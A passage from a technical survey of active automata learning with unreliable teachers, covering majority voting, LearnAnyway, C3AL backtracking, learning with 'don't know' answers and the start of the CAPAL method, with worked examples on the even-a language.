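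A fixed number of repeats wastes questions on words where the answers already agree. In their experiments with conventional learners, Ferreira and colleagues repeated each test a minimum number of times, then stopped once at least 80% of the answers agreed. If they reached a maximum number of repeats without that agreement, they took the majority answer. They tried minimums and maximums of 5 and 10, 10 and 20, and 20 and 30 repeats.

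The choice of range makes a large difference when yes-or-no answers have an independent error rate of 10%. With a minimum of five answers, at least four of the first five are wrong for about 0.05% of words, which alone gives a 37% chance of storing at least one wrong answer over 1,000 words. With a range of 10 to 20, the vote ends after ten answers for 93% of words and takes fewer than 11 on average, yet the chance of storing any wrong answer over 1,000 words is below 1%. The adaptive rule therefore needs about a third as many questions as the 31 repeats from the formula.

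In the experiments, the conventional learners had an overall success rate of 79.5% with this kind of voting, and they failed more often as the noise increased. The highest noise level tested is unclear, because the paper gives it as a probability of 0.1 per symbol in its set-up and as 0.1% in its results.

Voting also becomes less effective as words get longer. If each letter again has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, the formula gives 26 repeats for a 6-letter word and more than 2,200 for a 60-letter one. From 69 letters onward, more than half of the answers are wrong, so a majority vote no longer reliably identifies the correct one.

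The learner can avoid this problem if the system reports an output after every letter and the noise affects only those reports. It can then hold a separate vote for each position, where the error rate is still 1%. Noise in the inputs is worse, because one wrong input can put the system in the wrong state for the rest of the word.

Repetition can also make equivalence answers more reliable. Chen and colleagues tested their learner with an equivalence answerer that failed to find an existing counterexample up to 10% of the time. With one call per hypothesis, the learner typically found the correct automaton in 80 to 95% of runs. They then allowed up to four calls, and the learner accepted a hypothesis only if none produced a counterexample. This reduces a 10% chance of missing a counterexample to 0.01%, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%. A majority vote would be the wrong rule here, because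 the answerer never invented counterexamples and a single one was enough to refute the hypothesis. The calls also have to miss independently, so repeating the same set of test words would not help.

### When the majority is wrong

Majority voting works only if the error rate is below one half for each word, not just on average. If an answerer is right about b only 40% of the time, voting fails on b even if the answerer does well on other words.

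| Number of answers about b | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 31 | 13% |
| 101 | about 2% |

Chen and colleagues call an error persistent whenever the correct answer comes up less than half the time. Repeating such a query and taking a majority vote makes the result more stable but also more likely to be wrong. Their definition therefore includes answerers that sometimes change their answer, since a majority vote doesn't correct their errors any more than it corrects a wrong answer that never changes.

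They looked for such errors in OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini. Using a fixed prompt, they asked it whether various binary numbers were divisible by 3 and collected 30 answers for each. They set the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, to 0.9. For several numbers, fewer than half of the answers were correct.

Thirty answers are enough to identify a strong bias but not a weak one. Near 50%, the standard error is about nine percentage points, so a number with 45% correct answers could easily have a true rate above one half. A model that was right half the time would get 6 or fewer answers correct out of 30 less than once in a thousand trials, so chance is a poor explanation for a score that low.

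Even a few biased words limit what repetition can achieve. If an answerer is biased toward the wrong answer on a random 1% of words, unlimited repetition leaves only a 13% chance that 200 stored answers are all right. Repetition removes only the transient errors on the other words.

Changing how a question is asked can help when repeating it can't. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step before answering, its error rate fell from 15.6% to 6.8%, and the share of automata that L* learned exactly rose from 7.1% to 39.3%. They then added a second call to check the reasoning against the definition of the language, which could lead to a reversed answer or a new attempt. This lowered the error rate to 4.4%, but L* still learned only 42.9% of the targets.

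### Checking a hypothesis against stored answers

Like L# and TTT, the framework of Ferreira and colleagues checks each hypothesis against stored answers before sending the system any new queries. The first stored observation that contradicts the hypothesis serves as a counterexample.

The check can't find every wrong answer. A hypothesis of the original L* always agrees with its table, so only answers from outside the table, such as those from earlier tests, can contradict the hypothesis.

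When the check finds a disagreement, either the hypothesis or the stored answer is wrong, and the check doesn't show which. The correct automaton passes only if every stored answer is correct, so its chance of passing is again (1 − e)^N. With 200 stored answers and an error rate of 1%, the check flags the correct automaton 87% of the time. A learner that treats the flagged word as a counterexample discards the correct automaton. This is how the stored 1 for aaaaa turned a correct three-state automaton for the divisible-by-3 language into a wrong six-state one.

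The learner can guard against this by asking about the disputed word again without using the cache. If the error on aaaaa was transient, a majority vote would almost certainly give 0, and the learner would keep the correct automaton. Repeating only the disputed questions also saves many queries. With 1,000 stored answers, an error rate of 1% and a correct hypothesis, the learner can expect about ten disputed words. Settling them at 21 repeats each takes about 210 questions, compared with 21,000 for voting on every word from the start. However, the learner never re-checks wrong answers that its hypothesis already agrees with, like the 0 for b in the even-a run. The vote also doesn't help if the answerer is biased on aaaaa, because the majority then confirms the wrong 1.

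The number of disagreements gives some indication of whether the hypothesis is wrong. A wrong transition near the start state usually affects many words. The first hypothesis after the wrong 0 for b, for example, misclassified half of all nonempty words. A handful of disagreements among 1,000 stored answers is closer to what a 1% error rate would produce with a correct hypothesis. But a hypothesis can be wrong on just a few words, like the four-state automaton that misclassified only b, so a small number of disagreements doesn't show that the hypothesis is correct.

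A comparison is more informative when the expected answer comes from a more reliable source than the cache. In their LearnLib example, Frohme and colleagues first check each hypothesis against a prepared set of critical runs and begin systematic tests only once it passes. If the expected results of those runs come from a correct specification, a failed check proves the hypothesis wrong on that word and gives the learner the correct answer, even if the cache contains the opposite.

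## Correcting stored answers from trusted counterexamples

If equivalence answers are reliable, receiving b as a counterexample proves that b belongs to the even-a language, no matter how often the teacher answers 0 to the membership query for b. L* does not use this classification. In 1997, Angluin and colleagues proved that a learner that uses it can recover from any finite number of persistent errors in polynomial time.

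### An adversary who lies about finitely many words

In their model, an adversary chooses which words get wrong membership answers and which counterexamples the learner receives. They call a membership query to such a teacher a malicious membership query. The adversary can make its choices during the run, in response to the learner's questions, but every wrong answer persists and every equivalence answer is correct.

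The learner's running time may grow polynomially with the size of the target, the length of the longest counterexample, and a bound B on the table-size of the set of wrongly answered words. Table-size is the number of words plus their total length, so an error on the word b counts as 2 and an error on a 20-letter word counts as 21.

The adversary can pick the words on which wrong answers do the most damage. Angluin and colleagues point out that a learner therefore tolerates a much lower rate of wrong answers in this model than when errors occur at random.

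### How LearnAnyway works

Their method, LearnAnyway, runs an ordinary learner such as L* and intercepts its questions. It keeps one store of counterexamples with their correct classifications and another of the membership answers received since the last restart.

1. When the inner learner asks about a word, LearnAnyway first looks in the counterexample store. If the word is there, LearnAnyway returns the stored classification. Otherwise it asks the teacher and records the answer.
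2. When the inner learner proposes a hypothesis or is ready to output one, LearnAnyway asks the teacher whether it is correct. A "yes" ends the run.
3. If the teacher returns a counterexample x, LearnAnyway stores x with the opposite of the hypothesis's classification.
4. LearnAnyway then checks whether the teacher gave the wrong membership answer for x. If so, it deletes all the membership answers, keeps the counterexamples, and restarts the inner learner from the beginning. If not, the inner learner processes x as usual.

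On the even-a language with the wrong answer 0 for b, L* makes five membership queries and proposes its faulty two-state automaton. The teacher returns b as a counterexample, which contradicts the stored 0, so LearnAnyway restarts L*. L* now gets the answer 1 for b from the counterexample store and queries the teacher only on ε, a, aa and ab. Its next hypothesis is correct. The run takes nine membership queries and two equivalence queries, compared with five and one when every answer is correct.

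Restarting is wasteful, but it works with any inner learner. LearnAnyway doesn't have to identify which rows, leaves or basis nodes the wrong answer produced, because it discards them all.

Deleting the membership answers is safe only if errors are persistent. A teacher with transient errors could answer different words wrongly after each restart, so the number of wrong words would have no limit. For such a teacher, Angluin and colleagues recommend caching the first answer to every word. The learner has to keep this cache across restarts. The cache also reduces the number of queries. In the even-a run, L* would need no new membership queries after the restart.

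### Why the restarts end

Between two restarts, all the membership answers and counterexamples the inner learner receives are consistent with a single language L′, which is the target language with the membership of each wrongly answered word flipped. The membership answers are consistent with L′ by definition. The counterexamples are too, because a counterexample that contradicted a membership answer would have caused a restart.

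The inner learner therefore behaves as if L′ were its target and all answers were correct. If L′ has a small automaton, the learner finds it in polynomial time unless a restart comes first. If L′ is not the real target, the teacher must then return a counterexample, which can only be a wrongly answered word and so triggers a restart.

After each restart, the counterexample store contains the correct answer for one more word on the adversary's list, so a list of k words allows at most k restarts. After the last restart, the inner learner receives no more wrong answers and finds the target.

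The automaton for L′ has at most n + B states. Each counterexample that doesn't cause a restart adds a distinct row, so L* makes at most n + B equivalence queries between restarts and at most (k + 1)(n + B) in total. For the even-a language with one wrong 20-letter word, the bound is 2 × 23 = 46 queries. LearnAnyway never uses B, so it can run without an advance estimate of the number of errors.

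The proof requires the class of languages to be "polynomially closed under finite exceptions". This means that changing the classification of finitely many words gives another member of the class, whose size is at most polynomial in the original size and the table-size of the exceptions. Regular languages meet this condition, as do Boolean decision trees, which classify an input by testing its variables one at a time. Extending an input's path until it tests every variable, then reversing the result at the end, makes an exception for that input alone.

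Monotone formulas, which use "and" and "or" but not "not", fail the condition. The formula "x or y" is true when both variables are true. Making that one case an exception gives a function that is true when only x is true but false when both are, which no monotone formula can express. A learner for monotone formulas may then receive answers that no monotone formula fits, and the proof no longer bounds its running time. Angluin and colleagues solve this by attaching a list of exceptions to each formula and learning the larger class. Bisht, Bshouty and Khoury (2004), in *Learning with Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, prove a similar result for classes that are closed under projection, which for Boolean functions usually means that fixing some of the variables gives another function in the class. They report that their algorithm can also handle errors in equivalence queries.

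### Correcting the observation table without a restart

L* can also correct its table directly. When the learner receives b as a counterexample, it changes every cell for b to 1 and compares the rows again.

| Table | Row | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three states (suffixes ε, a) | b | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Four states (suffixes ε, a, b) | ε | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Four states (suffixes ε, a, b) | b | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

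Every row is now either (1, 0) or (0, 1) in the three-state table, and either (1, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 0) in the four-state table. Both tables are closed and consistent, so L* can build the correct two-state automaton without a new membership query. If the learner makes the correction the first time b comes back, it never adds a third state, because changing that one cell gives the table of the correct run.

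The extra columns stay, but once their answers are correct, they can't separate prefixes with the same residual. In the corrected four-state table, column b repeats column ε. The extra columns do make later rows take more work to fill.

The same correction works for the wrong answer of 1 stored for a. Changing that answer to 0 makes a's row (0, 0), the same as ab's, so the three states become two.

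Correcting the table in place keeps the limit of (k + 1)(n + B) equivalence queries. Each counterexample either corrects a wrong word or adds a distinct row. A correction may reduce the number of distinct rows, which must then grow again, but this can happen only k times. If a correction leaves the table not closed or not consistent, L* makes its usual repairs. Variants that allow only one chosen prefix per state must also remove duplicates, such as b once its row equals that of ε.

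A learner can also check each new hypothesis against the stored counterexamples before it asks the teacher, which saves equivalence queries after a restart. If the counterexamples are correct, this check can't discard a correct automaton, but a similar check against ordinary cached answers can, as happened with the wrong 1 for aaaaa. Chen and colleagues also use the counterexamples to find missing states. If two counterexamples with different classifications lead to the same state, their learner looks for a suffix to separate them.

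### When the equivalence answers are wrong

LearnAnyway gives counterexamples priority over membership answers, so a false counterexample can do more harm than in plain L*. When the teacher wrongly returned bb as a counterexample to the correct even-a automaton, plain L* kept that automaton because it received a correct membership answer for bb. LearnAnyway stores 0 for bb without making a membership query, so it can end up with the five-state automaton instead.

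If the teacher later returns bb with the correct label, as a counterexample to that five-state automaton, the counterexample store contains both 0 and 1 for bb. LearnAnyway has no rule for choosing between them, because such a conflict can't happen in its model. The conflict does prove that one of the equivalence answers was wrong.

A learner that replaces the equivalence query with reliably classified random test words can correct an error only if the sample contains a counterexample. The sample of 508 words for the four-state automaton will probably contain b, which sends plain L* into a loop but lets this learner correct its table. An error on a particular 20-letter word is much harder to find. Even a sample of 2,000 words has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of containing that word, so the learner will almost certainly stop with the extra states still in place.

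The method also needs a source of counterexamples that doesn't share the persistent errors in the membership answers. Chen and colleagues describe an example in which a language model classifies driving trajectories by whether they follow a city's conventions, while a driving simulator tests the proposed automata and supplies the counterexamples. The accuracy of the corrections therefore depends on the accuracy of the simulator's results.

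### Why long counterexamples are expensive

The polynomial guarantee depends on B, the limit on errors in the whole run. No such limit exists if the teacher answers a fixed share of new words wrongly. A 60-letter counterexample can add 120 rows. With one new answer per row and an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one error is about 70%.

To correct a wrong answer, the learner needs the teacher to return the misclassified word itself as a counterexample. Until then, the error can keep adding states, and searching for them leads the learner to ask more long questions. If the learner asks more than 100 new questions on average after each correction, then at a 1% error rate it picks up errors faster than it removes them.

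Chen and colleagues conclude that using LearnAnyway naively is impractical for this reason, though it still learned more of their targets than plain L*. They studied the effect of counterexample length with TTT as the inner learner. The target was the language of words with more than three a's and more than two b's, which needs 20 states. Even for a small, regular target like this, the teacher can return long counterexamples if it doesn't look for short ones.

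### When the teacher can say "I don't know"

A teacher can avoid some wrong answers by saying "I don't know" instead of guessing. Angluin and colleagues call a question a limited membership query if the answer is always either correct or "I don't know". The simplest way to handle each "I don't know" is to replace it with an arbitrary 0 or 1 and run LearnAnyway. A wrong guess is then an ordinary persistent error, which a counterexample can correct. Regular languages therefore remain learnable in polynomial time when the teacher says "I don't know" about finitely many words.

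This holds even if the final automaton has to classify those words correctly. A learner designed for the lenient rule, under which their classification doesn't matter, can store the classification of each such word that is returned as a counterexample, then restart. With ℓ such words, this multiplies the work by roughly ℓ.

Instead of guessing when the teacher answers "I don't know", a learner can run one copy of itself for each possible answer. If the original learner needs at most m questions and gets ℓ such replies, this takes at most 2^ℓ(m − ℓ + 1) + ℓ − 1 questions. For m = 100 and ℓ = 10, that is 93,193. Angluin and colleagues construct a class for which this exponential growth is essentially unavoidable. In that class, a few elements encode which block contains the target's one remaining element, and the teacher answers "I don't know" about all of them. Automata avoid this growth because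 they stay small when finitely many exceptions are added.

Knowing which answers are missing can still greatly reduce the number of questions a learner needs. In another of their constructions, each target consists of four out of 16 elements plus one more that identifies those four, which gives 1,820 possible targets. If the teacher says "I don't know" about four of the 16 elements and answers correctly about the rest, only 16 combinations remain, and the learner needs at most 32 questions in total. A lying teacher can answer "no" to every membership query. These answers are wrong for only five elements but give the learner no information, so it may need 1,819 questions.

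### Learning from an incomplete teacher

The 1997 model treats missing answers as a handicap. A different approach is needed when the teacher has no answer for most words, or when their classification doesn't matter. Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026) describe a learner for this case in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*. The teacher has one set of words that the automaton must accept and another that it must reject, and answers "don't care" for all others. The learner seeks the smallest automaton that classifies both sets correctly. A validity query replaces the equivalence query and returns counterexamples only from these two sets.

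Missing answers make it harder to decide which prefixes lead to the same state. A prefix with no recorded answer could match a prefix answered 1 or one answered 0, but those two can't match each other. The learner has to find an assignment of prefixes to states that is consistent for all of them at once. Even for regular languages, deciding whether an automaton with a given number of states can separate the strings answered 1 from those answered 0 is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

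Like L#, the learner stores answers in an observation tree and keeps a basis of nodes that are all apart from one another. It also keeps a number h, the smallest number of states that the next hypothesis could have. It then applies four rules, in this order of priority:

1. If a node is apart from every basis node, add it to the basis and increase h if necessary.
2. Ask about short continuations of the basis nodes. With s nodes in the basis, these have at most h − s + 1 letters.
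3. If a one-letter extension of a basis node could still match two basis nodes, ask about it followed by a suffix that separates those two.
4. Use an SMT solver, a program that searches for a solution to a set of logical constraints, to look for an automaton with at most h states that reproduces all recorded answers. If there is none, increase h by one. Otherwise, submit the automaton as a validity query. If a counterexample comes back, ask about it and all its prefixes.

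On the even-a language, suppose the teacher says "I don't know" about b instead of wrongly answering 0. The learner asks about ε, a, b, aa and ab. The node b could match either ε or a, but the suffix a separates those two, so the learner asks about ba. The answer is 0, which rules out a. The only two-state automaton that fits is now the correct one. The missing answer adds one membership query, while a wrong 0 makes L* loop forever.

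The learner classifies b correctly here because the smallest automaton happens to treat b like the other words with an even number of a's. This doesn't work for a word that is an exception to the pattern. If the target contains every word over the letter a except a itself, and the teacher says "I don't know" about a, the smallest automaton has one state and accepts everything, including a. Under the lenient rule, this automaton counts as correct.

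The method handles missing answers but not wrong ones. It treats every 0 and 1 as a fixed constraint, so after a wrong 0 for b the solver can only produce automata that reject b. If the teacher returns b as a counterexample, the learner already has an answer for it and makes no progress. Laumen and colleagues mention that the learner could infer a counterexample's classification from the hypothesis instead of asking. LearnAnyway gets its corrections this way. To repair the error, the learner would also have to replace the stored 0 with that classification.

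The tests covered 1,900 problems based on random automata with 4 to 23 states. In each problem, the teacher could classify only 20 random 30-letter words and their prefixes, at most 601 words. The new learner solved 1,805 problems within 200 seconds each, compared with 1,073 for an earlier learner based on L*. For automata with 23 states, it solved 54 of 95 problems, and the earlier learner solved four. The solver took more than 95% of the running time on most problems.

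The learner always stops with a smallest automaton if the set of words it must accept is regular and the validity answers are correct. However, the proven upper bound on the number of questions is exponential, and whether a polynomial number is enough is an open problem. The 1997 polynomial result doesn't settle this, because it depends on the table-size of the unanswered words, and here there are usually infinitely many such words.

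A second set of experiments used control software for lithography machines made by ASML. The automata had to recognise which valid inputs trigger a bug, and could classify invalid inputs either way. The new learner was faster than an earlier L*-based method on 26 of 27 programs, in one case taking 75 seconds instead of more than five hours. On the remaining program it was slower and returned six states to the earlier method's four. Laumen and colleagues attribute such cases to their use of randomised tests instead of a perfect validity query. These tests can miss a counterexample, so a learner may accept an automaton that is too small.

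## Backtracking by revising the store and rebuilding the learner

LearnAnyway can correct a wrong answer only if a reliable counterexample exposes it. Often there is no reliable source of counterexamples, because the same noisy system answers the membership queries and runs the tests. But if the errors are transient, the system will sometimes give two different answers for the same word, one of which must be wrong. By then the learner may have built on the wrong one, so it needs a way to withdraw an answer.

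### Why a learner cannot withdraw one answer

After the wrong 0 for b, L* added the suffix a because the answers for aa and ba differed. Both answers were correct, but L* compared them only because the wrong 0 had made the rows for a and b equal. To undo everything that followed from the error, L* would need a record of this chain of reasons. Its table contains prefixes, suffixes and answers, but not the reason each prefix or suffix was added.

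Ferreira and colleagues trace the problem to the way conventional learners keep their observations only in the structure from which they build the hypothesis. A program that discards this structure also loses the answers in it and has to ask the system again. Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning (C3AL, pronounced "seal") keeps the observations in a separate store, so it can discard the learner's conclusions without losing the observations.

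### How the store answers the learner

C3AL targets Mealy machines, which output a symbol after every letter. A component called the Reviser sits between the learner and the system and holds all observations in a tree. Each path from the root spells an input word, and each step along it carries the output that the system gave at that point. The Reviser works with a few operations:

- **Lookup** follows a word through the tree and returns the stored outputs, or nothing if the path is incomplete.
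- **Update** adds a new observation. If it contradicts the tree, Update revises the tree and reports a conflict.
- **Check** compares a hypothesis with every stored observation and returns the first disagreement.
- **Test** runs new words on the system until one of them refutes the hypothesis or causes a conflict.

When the learner makes a membership query, the Reviser first tries Lookup. If Lookup finds nothing, the Reviser runs the word on the system and passes the result to Update. For an equivalence query, it tries Check and then Test.

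Whenever Update reports a conflict, the Reviser sends the learner a restart signal instead of an answer. The learner starts again from nothing, and the Reviser answers its questions from the revised tree. A deterministic learner such as L* asks the same questions as before until it reaches one whose answer has changed, and from there the run can differ. The restart therefore returns the learner to the point where the old answer first mattered, without any record of where that point was.

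This replay runs the system only for questions that the learner never asked before or whose answers the conflict removed. It works with any learner that a program can restart, and needs no access to the learner's rows, leaves or basis nodes. Fortz and colleagues describe the computing time it needs as extensive. Ferreira and colleagues accept this because communication with the system usually takes far longer.

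A program could save some of this computation by returning to a state saved before the error. LearnLib would allow this because it can suspend and resume a learning process, as Frohme and colleagues describe. The program could also prune a discrimination tree, the method that Ferreira, van Heerdt and Silva built for software that changes. Pruning normally requires new queries to sift the leaves again, but a store like the Reviser's could answer many of them.

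The Reviser never answers "yes" to an equivalence query. It ends the run when the selected hypothesis has passed a fixed number of tests or the run reaches a query limit.

### A transient error that a later test contradicts

This example uses the even-a language again. The system reports at the start and after every letter whether the word so far belongs to the language. L* runs on top of the Reviser, and the first report about b is wrong.

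| Word run on the system | Reports, starting with ε | Effect on the tree |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | Adds ε |
| a | 1, 0 | Adds a |
| b | 1, 0 (wrong) | Adds b with the wrong answer |
| aa | 1, 0, 1 | Adds aa |
| ab | 1, 0, 0 | Adds ab |
| ba (test) | 1, 1, 0 | Contradicts the answer for b |

After the first five runs, L* proposes the faulty two-state automaton, in which b leads from the start state to the rejecting state. Check finds no disagreement, because the hypothesis reproduces all the answers so far, including the wrong 0. Test then happens to choose the word ba. The system reads b first, and this time it outputs 1 after b.

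Update replaces the 0 for b with 1, adds ba and reports a conflict. L* restarts and requests the values for ε, a, b, aa and ab. The Reviser supplies all five from the tree, so the error leads to no additional membership queries. L* then proposes the correct automaton.

A conventional learner that kept its first answer for b would have treated ba as an ordinary counterexample and added a third state.

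### Which of two conflicting observations to keep

Ferreira and colleagues propose two rules for Update. Under the most-recent rule, the Reviser always keeps the new observation. It finds the first letter at which the outputs differ, deletes the whole branch from there on and puts the new observation in its place. In their example, the tree contains the outputs aab for the input aaa, and aaa for the input aab. A new run on aaa gives abb, which differs at the second letter. The Reviser deletes everything after the first letter on that branch, including the observation for aab, even though aab was not the input in the new run.

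Deleting the branch makes sense if noise corrupted an input, because the system may then have been in the wrong state for the rest of the run. If noise corrupted only one output, the later outputs were correct, but the Reviser still discards them.

Under the most-frequent rule, the Reviser keeps every observation with a count. Lookup returns the output that occurred most often at each step, and the more recent output wins a tie. The Reviser restarts the learner only when the leading output changes. Suppose that six runs pass through b and report 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1:

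| Observation of b | Most-recent rule stores | Most-frequent rule returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, restart | 1, restart |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 (wrong) | 0, restart | 1 |
| 1 | 1, restart | 1 |

The fifth observation shows the weakness of the most-recent rule, which lets a wrong answer replace a right one that three runs had confirmed. If each report independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the stored answer is wrong 10% of the time, however often the system has passed through b. About 18% of repeat observations differ from the one before and cause a restart. Under the most-frequent rule, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks as observations accumulate, as in majority voting.

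The damage from a bad replacement may not last long. Suppose that, after the correction in the even-a run, Test runs bab and the system again wrongly reports 0 for b. The Reviser stores the 0, and L* restarts and rebuilds the faulty two-state automaton. Check refutes this hypothesis without a system run, because the tree contains 0 for ba and the hypothesis gives 1. To process this counterexample, L* needs new answers about words that begin with b. In the first of those runs, the system passes through b again and will probably report 1 for it, so L* restarts again and rebuilds the correct automaton.

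The most-recent rule suits a system whose behaviour really changes, for instance after a software update. If the tree held 100 observations of the old output, the most-frequent rule would need 100 observations of the new one before it switched.

### Choosing the final automaton

With conflicts, the latest hypothesis may be worse than an earlier one, so C3AL can instead return the hypothesis that appeared most often. This offsets much of the instability of returning the latest one. Suppose the store holds 1,000 answers, each wrong with an independent probability of 0.1%, and later runs keep re-observing them. At any given moment, the chance that the entire store is correct is 37%, while the chance that one particular answer is the only wrong one is about 0.04%. The correct hypothesis should therefore recur more often than any particular wrong one.

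A conventional learner with the same error rate has no way to try again if its first 1,000 answers include an error, which happens 63% of the time.

The count should leave out hypotheses that Check refutes. After each restart, the learner proposes the same small, incomplete automata before it reaches the larger ones, so a plain count could select one of the incomplete automata.

### How C3AL performed under noise

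Ferreira and colleagues tested C3AL on 36 Mealy machines that earlier projects had learned from real systems. The machines had 4 to 66 states and 7 to 22 input symbols. The team applied three levels of noise, which replaced individual symbols with random ones either in the inputs that reached the system or in the outputs that came back. The learners were L* with Rivest and Schapire's counterexample search, Kearns–Vazirani, TTT and L#. The team ran every combination of target, noise and settings 100 times.

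Both set-ups used the adaptive voting rule with the same three ranges of repeats, so the experiment compares voting alone with voting combined with backtracking. C3AL used the most-recent rule for its tree and returned the most frequent hypothesis.

C3AL found the correct automaton in 95.5% of runs overall, compared with 79.5% for the conventional set-up. In 70% of the experiments, C3AL provided the better configuration, meaning a higher success rate or the same rate with fewer tests.

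The noise levels were almost certainly 1%, 5% and 10% per symbol. The paper gives them both as probabilities (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) and as percentages (0.01%, 0.05% and 0.1%), but the results fit only the probabilities. On a small target named PIN, with input noise at the highest level, the best conventional configuration used 20 to 30 repeats and succeeded in only 20 of 100 runs. If the noise had affected 0.1% of symbols, even a 100-symbol word would have come through intact about 90% of the time, and a vote over 20 repeats would almost never have failed. At 10% per symbol, a 20-symbol word comes through intact only about 12% of the time, which makes failures on this scale plausible.

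The detailed results list the best configuration of each set-up for each target and type of noise. Averaging them by noise level shows where backtracking helps:

| Noise per symbol | Average success, conventional | Average success, C3AL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 86% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 56% | 86% |

The results list no configuration for nine combinations at the highest level, and these averages count them as failures. Across all three levels, the averages are about 81% and 95%, close to the published totals. The headline figures therefore seem to describe well-tuned learners. Someone with a new system would not know in advance which learner and number of repeats work best.

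At the lowest level, the conventional set-up needed fewer tests than backtracking in 53 of the 72 experiments, in some cases less than half as many. At the two higher levels, it did better in only 11.

C3AL's advantage at higher noise comes largely from needing fewer repeats. On the PIN target with 5% input noise, it succeeded in all 100 runs with 5 to 10 repeats and a measured effort of about 26,000. The conventional set-up needed 20 to 30 repeats and an effort of about 106,000, and still failed in nine runs. (The effort figures probably count symbols, because some exceed the limit of 10 million queries per run.) C3AL needs fewer repeats because it can remove a few wrong answers later, while a conventional learner has to keep them all out. Where both set-ups had meaningful success rates, however, C3AL saved only 6% of tests on average.

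Voting almost always failed on some targets. With 10% input noise, the conventional set-up learned the Linux TCP client correctly in one run out of 100, while C3AL did so in 99. At the same noise level, C3AL succeeded in only 31 runs on another target, model3. Some of the smallest machines were harder to learn than larger ones because they had about twice as many input symbols, which meant more queries and more chances for an error.

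All of this noise was simulated, with a fixed probability per symbol. Ferreira and colleagues suggest trying the most-frequent rule for updating the tree when noise is high, but they did not test it. They also exclude attackers who deliberately alter the answers. Fortz and colleagues, writing in 2026, still see no general consensus on how to handle noise. They describe one alternative, learning a stochastic or non-deterministic automaton, which makes the noise part of the model instead of removing it.

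### Errors that cause no conflict

Backtracking requires a contradiction, and a persistent error never produces one. If the system reports 0 for b every time, Lookup, Check and Test all agree on the 0, so the run never restarts and ends with the wrong four-state automaton.

An answerer that is right about b only 40% of the time, like the biased language model in Chen and colleagues' experiments, does cause conflicts, but neither rule resolves them correctly. The most-recent rule stores the wrong answer 60% of the time and keeps restarting the learner, while the most-frequent rule settles on the wrong answer.

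Even transient errors can stay hidden if the system gives only one yes or no per word. In the worked example, the run on ba would then have left the wrong 0 in the tree. The Reviser answers repeated membership queries from the tree, so only a test on b itself could contradict that 0.

Such tests are rare. Suppose test words over two letters have a 1% chance of ending at each point, including before the first letter, so their average length is 99. About half begin with b, but only one in 200 is the word b. For a particular six-letter word, one test in 68 begins with it and one in 6,800 equals it. Under this distribution, the learner gets 100 times as many chances to catch the error if the system reports after every letter, whatever the length of the word.

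Ferreira and colleagues note that C3AL has to re-check every observation eventually. With Mealy machines, ordinary tests already do this, because each one also re-checks its prefixes. For other cases, they suggest reserving a share of the tests for the oldest stored observations. They tried shares from 20% to 99% in part of their experiments and found no significant difference in success rates, but those experiments used Mealy machines. The share could matter much more with yes-or-no answers. If a store holds 1,000 answers and every fifth test re-checks the oldest one, the learner re-checks each answer once every 5,000 tests.

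Ferreira and colleagues say that the main ideas carry over to automata that only accept or reject, but Update would have to change. A new answer for b doesn't show whether the stored answer for ba is right, so the Reviser should replace only the answer for b and keep the rest of the branch.

C3AL's design also allows a specification or other partial model to supply information before the Reviser runs the system. If a specification includes b in the language, it contradicts the system's wrong answer, which rerunning a persistently wrong system would never do. The Reviser would then need a third rule that ranks sources by reliability. Under the most-recent rule, the next run through b would overwrite the correct answer, and under the most-frequent rule, repeated wrong answers would eventually outnumber it.

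## Comparing states by many answers instead of one

C3AL cannot correct a persistent error, because the system gives the same wrong answer every time. A learner can still limit the damage by giving each answer less weight. L* separates two prefixes as soon as their answers differ on one suffix. Another learner could compare them on many suffixes and separate them only if the answers differ on a larger share than errors would explain. If the prefixes have the same residual, a few scattered errors would make their answers differ on only a small share of suffixes.

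### Approximate learning without equivalence queries

Ron and Rubinfeld's polynomial-time algorithm needs only membership queries and tolerates random persistent errors at any fixed rate below one half. *Learning Fallible Deterministic Finite Automata* describes the teacher as a truth table in which each entry is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others. The algorithm uses the structure of automata to correct most of the wrong entries and reaches any desired precision short of perfection. Precision is measured under the uniform distribution, which gives equal weight to every word in a finite set, such as all words of one length.

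A learner that has only membership answers can at best approximate the target language. The even-a language and the four-state language L′ from the earlier runs differ only on the string b. The learner can tell them apart only by the answer for b, which is wrong with a fixed probability no matter how often the learner asks.

Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman (2001) study the same kind of noise for Boolean formulas in *Learning with Queries Corrupted by Classification Noise* and point out another limit. The teacher has a tiny chance of being wrong about every input, in which case the learner sees the exact opposite of the target and cannot detect the error. With ten binary variables and an error rate of 40%, that chance is below 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰, so this limit matters only in theory.

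### How many differing answers to expect

Let h be the error rate, and suppose errors on different words are independent. For two prefixes u and v and a suffix e, the learner compares the recorded answers for ue and ve.

If u and v have the same residual, the correct answers are equal, and the recorded ones differ only if exactly one of them is wrong. The expected share of differing answers is therefore

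p0 = 2h(1 − h).

Chen and colleagues call this the noise floor. At an error rate of 10% it is 18%.

If the correct answers for ue and ve differ, the recorded answers differ when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of that is (1 − h)² + h², which equals 1 − p0. Now suppose that u and v truly differ on a share d of the suffixes. The expected share of differing recorded answers is

(1 − d)p0 + d(1 − p0) = p0 + d(1 − 2p0) = p0 + d(1 − 2h)².

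The same result follows from Jackson and colleagues' equations for pairs of noisy labels, as long as the two words differ. Errors shrink the true difference d by the factor (1 − 2h)², which is 0.64 at an error rate of 10%. At 50% the factor is zero, and the recorded answers contain no information about d.

### How CAPAL works

CAPAL (Class-query Active, Persistent-noise-Aware Learning) is the learner that Chen and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. It builds this comparison into L*. They assume that membership answers contain persistent errors at an average rate below one half and that equivalence answers are always correct. CAPAL stores the first answer to every membership query and works as follows:

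1. Estimate h from a small number of queries and calculate p0. Chen and colleagues recommend an estimate on the high side, because a value of p0 that is too low leads to false differences.
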